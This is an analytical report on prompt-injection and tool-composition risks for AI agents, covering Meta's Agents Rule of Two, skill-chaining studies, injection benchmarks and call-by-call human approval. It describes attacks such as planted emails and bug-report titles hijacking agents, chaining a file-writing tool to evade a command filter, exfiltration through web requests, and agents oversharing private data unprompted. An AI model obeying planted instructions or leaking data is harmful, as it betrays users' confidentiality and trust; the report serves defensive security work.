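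The models had no working tools in this test, so complying could do no harm. The test measured their willingness, which the dangerous pair did not increase. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models working tools and made the same kind of request to each model nine times. Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the file every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. An agent's behavior therefore depends on the model as well as on the actions its tools make possible.

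In these tests the user openly asked for the harmful action and described it completely, so the skills could add little. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested pairs of skills in which one needs something from the other. The first skill could only look things up, such as a device or an access setting, and the second could change what the first had found. When the agent had both skills and neutral instructions that did not tell it to combine them harmfully, harm occurred in 33.6% of trials on average. With only the second skill, harm occurred in 1.4% of trials, and with only the first it never did.

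The contrast between one skill and two is partly a result of the scoring, because a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on a target that the first had found. The differences between models are more informative. With the same pairs of skills, the rate of harmful trials was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.5 did much worse than the older GPT-5.4, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will reduce this risk.

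Xie and colleagues express the risk of a sequence of skills as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that following it leads to harm. A more cautious model lowers a, but removing a skill that the sequence requires makes r zero for every model.

### Testing the combinations with attacks

Two studies from October 2026 tested combinations of skills that had passed review individually. One of them, *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), includes a case very close to the office assistant. The agent had one skill that reads an Outlook inbox and another that sends email to any address. The inbox held a message from a finance chief with contract amounts and vendor names, and a phishing message that asked for the audit-related emails. The user wrote only,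 "Help me check my emails, and handle what's needed." The agent sent the amounts and names to the attacker. When Li and colleagues repeated the test without the sending skill, the theft failed.

The attacker in this case knew which skills the agent had, and the phishing message named the one to use. The user's instruction was also unusually open-ended. The test still shows the effect of removing one member from a minimal unsafe set with the model, inbox and request unchanged.

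For their larger study, Li and colleagues searched 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. They linked two skills only if the agent could see the first skill's output and pass it to the second in a form the second accepts. They then looked for chains of linked skills that led, for example, from private data to an unauthorised network request, or from a stranger's text to the execution of code. They found 612 chains and, using three agent programs and three models, attacked each one by planting text where its first skill would read it. On average, 79.2% of the attacks succeeded.

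*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took eight kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor, and searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that together had the necessary capabilities. It found 560 such pairs. When the prompt described only a harmless task, such as checking a settings file for missing values, the agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 17.0% of trials. When the prompt also helped the agent connect the two skills, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 27.9%. Attackers who could also reword the skills succeeded considerably more often, and most of the reworded skills still passed security scanners.

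| Study | Combinations tested | Harm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 612 chains found by tracing how data can pass between skills | 79.2% | 16.5% for combinations matched only by risk labels |
| Zhou and colleagues | 560 pairs chosen for complementary capabilities | 17.0% with a harmless prompt | 3.1% for random pairs |

The success rates differ so much largely because the tests were different. Li and colleagues planted hostile text written to trigger each chain, allowed two attempts, and had already discarded chains that seemed unlikely to work. Zhou and colleagues used a harmless prompt and left the agent to connect the skills without such help. Neither 79.2% nor 17.0% is an estimate for the skills an ordinary user has installed. The 3.1% for random pairs comes closer, although it covers only eight kinds of harm.

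Simple lists of capabilities overstate how many tool combinations an attacker can readily use. Li and colleagues labelled 1,062 popular skills as possible sources or destinations of dangerous data and matched every source with every destination. This produced 829,462 combinations, whereas their own method found 13 chains among the same skills. Attacks on a sample of the matched combinations succeeded only 16.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for attacks with the same model on the 612 chains from the full collection. Their method may undercount dangerous chains, however, and they cannot say how many it missed.

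The two studies suggest different answers to how much a reviewer can learn by checking skills one at a time. Li and colleagues ran a Cisco scanner on the skills in their 612 chains. It rated every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and at least one skill unsafe in 522. A user who rejected every skill with a warning would have avoided most of these chains, but wouldn't have learned which combinations were dangerous. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the same company's scanner passed 98% of the original skills, partly because the study included only skills that had already passed a security check.

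Combinations can also defeat a safeguard built into a single tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 servers that offer tools through MCP. In one example, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses any command containing `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can have the first tool write a script that contains `rm` and the second tool run it. The second tool allows this because it checks only the command it receives, not the contents of the script.

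Zha and colleagues' program reported 27,123 possible flaws, and 31% of them required a chain of tools. They manually tested the reports for a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 19 of the 20 that involved chains. They then ran the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier steps, and the harm did not occur for any of them.

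## Which combinations are dangerous: all three capabilities, or some pairs too?

The check in the previous section fails an agent only if its tools supply all three capabilities. That test is right for theft of private data by a stranger, the only harm the trifecta describes. But agents can also delete files, make payments and pass on information by mistake, and some of these harms need only two capabilities.

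### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers published on 31 October, lists three properties that an agent can have in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises giving an agent no more than two of the three capabilities in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent should work only under supervision, through either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

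Meta took the idea partly from the trifecta and widened it in two places. B includes sensitive systems, such as the servers that run a company's products, as well as private data. C includes changes of state, such as deleting a file, editing a database or making a payment. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition.

Suppose the office assistant loses `fetch_url` and gains `delete_file`. It can read strangers' emails and the company's contracts but can't send anything out, so it passes the trifecta check. A planted email could still make it delete the contracts. Under Meta's rule, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. An approval tier based on consequences would also catch the deletion but would miss the theft through `fetch_url`, while property C of Meta's rule covers both.

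The trifecta also doesn't cover fraudulent payments. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Only one agent can read supplier email, and it has no access to the bank, so it can't act on an email telling it to pay someone. A single agent with access to both could send the money. Alhindi notes that limiting each agent's tools does not ensure that it uses them correctly, so the agent that approves payments can still approve a false invoice.

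Under the wider definition, `read_inbox` supplies both untrusted content and private data, so adding any tool that changes anything gives the agent all three properties. Read strictly, the rule requires supervision even for an assistant that only sorts mail into folders, because Meta sets no minimum size for a change. It is also unclear whether writing to an agent's own notes counts as a change. In comments also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger guessed that Meta meant only outward actions, but thought internal state would become crucial for agents that keep a permanent scratch pad.

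### The browser rule behind it

Meta's other model was a rule for writing code for Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser. Chromium's developers adopted the rule in 2019, according to Willison (2025). *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, tells them to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

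In an unsafe language such as C++, a programmer's mistake can let hostile input corrupt memory, and an attacker may then be able to take over the program. If the program can do anything its user can do, so can the attacker. Chrome's security team therefore generally refuses new code that combines untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A developer can remove one of the three by rewriting the code in a safer language, running it in a sandbox (a process with few privileges), or accepting input only from a source that the browser can verify cryptographically.

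In an agent, the model corresponds to the unsafe language, because hostile input can take control of it. Browser developers can replace C++ with Rust, but no model is yet guaranteed to resist prompt injection. By Chromium's reasoning, then, every agent already has one of the three properties, and an agent that reads strangers' text has a second, so it should not have high privilege. Meta's rule is more lenient. It divides privilege into access to sensitive things (B) and the power to act (C), and lets an agent that reads strangers' text have one of them. This rule works for data theft, which requires both B and C, but it is less obviously right for other harms.

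Chromium's experience also suggests that such a rule is hard to follow. The browser's networking code on Windows still breaks it, and Chromium's developers acknowledge that insisting on it keeps them from shipping some features.

### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. In the example, a spam email contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, and Meta describes three ways to prevent it.

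| Property that developers restrict | What Email-Bot may still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Work in a setting without real data, such as a test environment | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| Changes and outward communication | Send mail to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to anyone new |

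Restricting the senders protects the user only if those senders are trustworthy. An attacker may break into a friend's account, or a friend may forward a stranger's message without noticing the instructions in it. For the office assistant, the company would have to list every supplier before the assistant could compare prices.

Restricting what Email-Bot sends usually inconveniences the user least, which fits the vendors' habit of closing the outward channel first. But the restricted bot still sends email. Meta counts a property as absent once developers have put a sufficient control on it, so the agent's safety depends on how well that control works. For instance, a list of trusted recipients stops Email-Bot from mailing the inbox to a stranger. It may not stop the bot from sending phishing messages to the user's friends, another attack Meta mentions, because the friends are probably on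 the list.

Meta's other examples use controls of the same kind:

- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details. It asks a person to confirm every booking or payment, and opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed.
- A research assistant reads and fills in forms anywhere on the web, but its browser holds none of the user's logins.
- A coding agent changes a company's internal systems without asking each time, but a filter checks who wrote the data it reads. People review the filter's mistakes.

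The travel assistant's rule about addresses resembles the one Anthropic used for `web_fetch`, which Ayush Paul got around with links on his own website. Meta's version would be stronger if the developers never treated a page like Paul's as trusted, but an assistant that researches destinations has to open many pages by people its developers don't know.

Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session if the change would interrupt an attack, for example by turning off communication before the agent accesses internal systems.

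### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled each overlap between two of them "safe". Willison objected to one of these labels soon after praising the rule. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or systems, but an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

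Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk", and one of the rule's authors explained that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and was not meant to describe sufficient security.

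This reply answers the objection largely by definition. If an agent without private data causes serious harm, it must have had access to a sensitive system, so it had property B. But developers must decide in advance which systems the agent can reach, and they can get this wrong.

In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the bug reports on its public GitHub project. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its machine. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026) recounts that instructions in a report's title were enough to start an attack. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent's GitHub permissions allowed it only to read the project and write to bug reports. But it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that released new versions each night, and that process had access to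 the release credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could reach the credentials by tampering with the shared files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February. The company removed the agent within half an hour and tried to revoke the credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an outsider used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed a second, harmless program on users' machines. Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours.

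Cline's agent had a permission list that showed untrusted input and the power to act, but no access to anything sensitive. Ayzenberg's definition would count it as having that access (property B), but only someone who had traced the shared files would have known. So an agent that reads strangers' text and can run commands is low-risk only if it is really isolated, and a permission list does not establish that.

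The combination of untrusted content and private data can also cause harm, even if the agent can't act, because a planted instruction can change what the agent tells the user. For example, an email could make the office assistant report that a supplier's prices match the contract when they don't, and the employee might then pay too much. Developers may also have overlooked a way for data to leave the system, as Microsoft did with Copilot before the EchoLeak attack.

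### The charge of false security

Some critics thought a simple rule could do more harm than good. One argued in the online discussion after Willison's post that managers might take "safe" at face value and drop established security practices, especially if that saved money. The criticism of the first diagram was fair, and Meta conceded this by changing it.

The criticism is less fair to Meta's text, which lists the rule's limitations, though people will remember "choose two" more easily than the list. Meta says the rule does not cover, among other things, an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and false statements in its answers. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access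 its task requires.

The rule's exception for supervised agents seems a more serious weakness. Most assistants that people want need all three properties, and the rule permits all three as long as someone or something reliable checks the agent's work. SecurityWeek reports that Meta's own personal agent, Muse, can send email, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and that it runs on the same virtual machine that holds the user's data. Muse therefore has all three properties, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on supervision.

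Meta anticipated that human approval would be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and said it would research using other AI agents as supervisors. Such a supervisor would satisfy the rule only if it were reliable. If it were another language model reading the same hostile text, an attacker might mislead both the supervisor and the agent.

### How private, how untrusted and how wide?

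Meta's properties are yes-or-no, but the things they describe come in degrees. An agent that can see one shared calendar and an agent that can read ten years of email both count as having access to private data. Chromium's developers, by contrast, call high privilege "a relative term" and rank programs from the computer's firmware down to sandboxed processes. They also exempt a few input formats that they consider simple enough, or well enough tested, to handle safely at high privilege.

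Content varies just as much in trustworthiness, which people can easily misjudge. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which the hostile instructions arrived through a web form for prospective customers.

The capacity of an outward channel can be calculated. In Paul's attack on `web_fetch`, each request carried about 4.75 bits, so the number of requests needed to send a secret is its size in bits divided by 4.75, rounded up.

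| Secret | Size | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| A discount, as a whole percentage from 0 to 99 | 6.6 bits | 2 |
| A 16-digit card number | 53 bits | 12 |
| A contract of 100 kilobytes, uncompressed | 800,000 bits | About 168,000 |

A narrow channel would therefore protect the text of the contract fairly well, but the discount in it could leak in two requests. In the attack on the office assistant, the competitor wanted only the discounts. The safe width of a channel depends on how short the most valuable secret is, which developers may not know in advance.

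Rating each property by degree helps developers decide which agents to restrict first and how closely to supervise them. The ratings are less reliable for deciding whether an agent can have all three properties without supervision, because developers would have to estimate three degrees that an attacker can influence or choose. A yes-or-no rule is cruder, but developers can apply it without guessing how clever the attacker will be.

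### Leaks without an attacker

An agent with private data and an outward channel can leak the data even if nobody attacks it, by including too much in a message. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who asks an agent to send an update about a job candidate, using information from email and documents. The agent finds the candidate's background check and includes sensitive details from it in the message to the hiring manager, who did not need them.

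Guo and colleagues tested twelve agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 936 office tasks of this kind. The agents worked with realistic copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, filled with invented data. In each task, the agent was not supposed to disclose some facts to certain recipients, and it could finish the work without doing so. Some of these programs may have let the agents read text written by strangers, but no one had planted instructions in that text.

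The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so incompetence does not explain these leak rates. Repeating the tasks exposed more leaks. Over five attempts at each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing without asking for the protected facts. For example, they asked for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something.

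The agents protected information that looks secret in any setting much better than information that is sensitive only because of who receives it. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

Ordinary tool permissions do not address this problem. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that they control whether an agent may use a tool, but not which private details it may include in the call. The human resources agent needed permission to send the update, and the same permission let it send the background check.

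A company could forbid the pair altogether. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy under which an agent that reads the company's database can't also send external email or make web requests. This is stricter than Meta's rule because it applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted content. It would prevent many thefts and accidental leaks to outsiders, but an agent could no longer look up a customer's order and email the customer about it. The policy also would not have protected the job candidate if the hiring manager worked for the same company.

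The table below gives the worst likely outcome for each pair of properties and for all three together. It assumes that developers assigned the properties based on their knowledge of the agent, which may be incomplete.

| What the agent has | Worst outcome | Does it take an attacker? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content and private data or sensitive systems | The user acts on a false answer, or data leaves through a channel the developers overlooked | Yes | EchoLeak |
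| Untrusted content and the power to change things or communicate | A stranger uses the agent to reach a sensitive system that the developers thought was out of its reach | Yes | Cline's bug-report agent |
| Private data or sensitive systems and the power to change things or communicate | The agent discloses private data or destroys something important by mistake | No | The job candidate's background check in Guo and colleagues' study |
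| All three | A stranger steals private data, takes money or destroys records through the agent | Yes | The attacks on the GitHub and Supabase connectors |

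## Are current models resistant enough to hold all three capabilities?

Giving an agent all three capabilities would matter far less if models reliably ignored planted instructions, although agents would still overshare by mistake, as they did in Guo and colleagues' office tasks. Some people at Anthropic think their coding agent, Claude Code, has nearly reached that point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the test results behind this view. Willison (2026), in a reply with the same title, quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who thought the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

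### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) describes how Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. According to Willison, the new attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

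They did this with adaptive attacks. The easy way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of hostile texts against it. An adaptive attacker tries a text, sees how the defended system responds, rewrites the text and tries again. Nasr and colleagues automated this in three ways:

- In a search, a language model wrote candidate texts, other models scored them, and the attacker modified them further.
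- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model practised on the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each and learned from the responses.
- Gradient methods used the target model's internal calculations to find changes that would make it more likely to obey. These worked least well.

People did better than any of the automated methods. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, and the participants defeated all 12 defences.

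Nasr and colleagues hoped that tougher testing would eventually lead to reliable defences, but Willison did not expect any soon. Models have improved since then, so the 90% figure does not show how current ones perform. It is still a good reason to ask whether the attackers could adapt whenever a reported success rate is low.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's view is an evaluation it commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times per model. In each scenario, an agent comes across planted instructions while working on a task. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

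The Claude models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Trajectory Labs also tested the models without these checks.

| Model | Successful attacks with automatic checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
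| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (42 of 720) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Most of Claude's resistance seems to have come from the models themselves. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by about 70%, but the model still failed much more often with checks than the Claude models did without them.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. The attacks could still work, since 137 of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Claude models in the test never faced an attacker who could adjust to their responses, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke defences that had looked nearly perfect.

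The percentages allow only a rough comparison between the two companies. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also connected all the agents to a browser through its own simple tools, so the test left out any protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Those protections might have changed either company's results.

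### What zero in 720 can establish

Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in a test does not mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would almost always have produced at least one success. For 720 attempts:

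(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.42%

So the true rate could be as high as about one in 240.

This treats the 720 attempts as 720 separate pieces of evidence, but Trajectory Labs ran only 72 different scenarios. A model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore the same instruction in the same task the next time. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike, and the test contains only 72 independent observations:

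(1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.1%

The right bound is between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how much the ten runs of a scenario vary. Three models passed, but this does not narrow the range much because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. According to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Johann Rehberger reported an attack in August 2026 that worked about 80% of the time on Opus 5 in auto mode. This is compatible with zero in 720 because Trajectory Labs measured how often a given set of attacks works, whereas Rehberger looked for one that does, as a criminal would.

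### Results for newer models

Several of these models now have successors. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models, including some of the newest, on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks include attacks with aims such as data theft and ransomware, modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have discovered.

| Model | Successful attacks | Margin of error (95%) |
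|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |

The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error are too wide to rank models with similar results, such as the two versions of Gemini 4, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is probably real.

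Newer models are usually more resistant to attacks, but not always. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5.2 did no better than the older Opus 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, against which 31.4% of the attacks succeeded.

Opus 5 failed in 10.0% of these tests, but none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts against it in auto mode succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary just as widely. Its failure rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

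| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Not applicable | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic checks | 0% | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, without them | 0.09% (average for Claude models) | 19.03% |
| FrontierBreach | 10.0% | 33.3% |

The tests used different tasks, attacks and software. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, while Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum. PromptArmor, a security firm, advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a motive to choose attacks that work. But real attackers have the same motive, so the higher figures may be more realistic for a company that someone has decided to target.

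AI companies tend to report lower failure rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Only the indirect figure covers text planted by strangers, and it means that 2.87% of those attacks succeeded. As TechRepublic notes of the GPT-5.6 figures, such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

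In Anthropic's published safety tests, cited by Digital Applied (2026), attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time when the model was working on code, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, which makes the Fable 5 figure more informative than most. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

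A model that resists attacks while editing code may be much easier to attack when it clicks through websites for an office worker. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

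### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker rarely has to stop at one attempt. The competitor in the office example could send an employee fifty differently worded emails, or send one to each of fifty employees, at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 5.83%, fifty attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

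1 − (1 − 0.0583)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same formula gives the following results for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models without automatic checks) | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.42% (lower of the two bounds for zero in 720) | 4% | 19% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's tests) | 25% | 77% | Over 99% |
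| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review) | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |

The Opus 4.6 figures cast doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. Given a 17.8% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts and near certainty well before 200. In Anthropic's tests, the rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios but kept failing in others however often the attacker tried.

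So the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeatedly attacking one target. It should be more accurate for an attacker who changes both the wording and the target each time, because every new combination is another chance to find a weak one. The 78.6% failure rate is lower than the formula predicts but still very high, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

Sending many emails increases the risk that someone notices, but an attacker can often subscribe to the same product and test the emails on a private account first. The attacker may then need to send the real target only one email, the version that worked in testing.

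The expected number of thefts also increases with the number of users. If 1,000 employees each receive one planted email, the company should expect about four thefts if their assistants act on 0.42% of the emails, and about 58 if they act on 5.83%.

### A failing grade, or better than a person?

Willison has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in security. As the table shows, a defence that stops 99% of attempts lets at least one of fifty through about 39% of the time. Developers can compare this with parameterised queries, which stop all SQL injections when used correctly.

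Cat Wu of Anthropic instead compares auto mode with the human reviewer it replaces. Willison quotes Wu as saying that, for prompt injection and data theft, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". In Anthropic's study, human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, which supports Wu's claim at least for visibly dangerous commands.

Willison does not dispute that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve actions all day. But he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he described one kind of attack that he did not think any version of auto mode could prevent.

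Wu's comparison is the right one for a company that has already decided to give an agent all three capabilities and must now choose who or what checks its actions. It does not justify that decision, because the company could instead remove one of the capabilities, which prevents the theft however easily the model is tricked. Automated checks can also fail together in a way that people don't, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while two employees may react differently to the same suspicious request. An attack that works on one customer will therefore probably work on others until the vendor fixes the weakness.

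If a company would accept a 1% chance of theft over fifty independent attempts, it would need a model that allows only about 0.02% of attacks to succeed. To establish this with 95% confidence, testers would need to see no successes in about 15,000 independent attempts, roughly twenty times as many as Trajectory Labs made per model. Each attempt would also have to be a different attack, as good as the ones a real attacker would choose.

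None of the tests above comes close to that. The best current models may already be resistant enough for someone whose agent handles little of value, because few attackers will bother to make fifty attempts. A company with contracts, customer records or passwords to protect should expect some attackers to make that many, and shouldn't treat a resistant model as a substitute for removing one of the three capabilities. Willison drew a similar lesson from the August results and resolved to work harder on ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

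## How well does approving calls one at a time work?

If a company can't rely on the model to ignore planted instructions, it can have someone check what the agent does. Usually, the agent proposes a single tool call and the user allows or refuses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined.

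Someone reviewing a single call can see exactly what the agent is about to do. Before work starts, nobody knows whether the agent will use `fetch_url` to open a supplier's price list or to send the company's discounts to a competitor, but the call shows the address. Call-level approval also lets the company keep `fetch_url` available despite the risk, and employees see a prompt only when their agent tries to use it.

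These advantages depend on the prompt containing what the reviewer needs to know, and on the reviewer reading it. Improving both at once is hard because a fuller prompt takes longer to read.

### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt for `fetch_url` describes only that call. It doesn't show where the agent got the address or the data in it, and those two facts, both from earlier calls, would reveal the office theft.

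An approval request often doesn't show the whole web address. Zhang and Pei (2026) note in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that agent interfaces typically shorten addresses or summarise what a tool returned, and that people who approve a search tool approve all its uses without seeing the individual addresses. Stolen data usually sits near the end of an address, the part most likely to be cut. Showing the full address would be an easy improvement, but it would not expose data that the model has encoded.

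Shell commands can be just as opaque. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what this deletes. In one project the command removes only the build files, while in another it removes the source code and its entire history. Even a careful reader of the approval prompt could not tell the two cases apart.

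Prompts like this contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. An agent's description of a step can also be wrong. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was that the agent carried out a different action from the one it described.

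Some leaks, such as EchoLeak, involve no tool call that sends the data, so they produce no prompt at all.

### How much attention people pay

Anthropic measured reviewers' attention in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

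Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to work out all four combinations.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the human reviewer and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. With reviewers this inattentive, keeping the human prompt alongside the automatic check stops very few additional commands.

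The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This increases the risk of data theft, because the reviewer becomes less likely to refuse dangerous commands as the agent's context fills up with private data and text from strangers.

The study's testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% does not apply to a theft disguised as an ordinary web request. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the exact figures would be more convincing if a team with no stake in the result replicated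 them.

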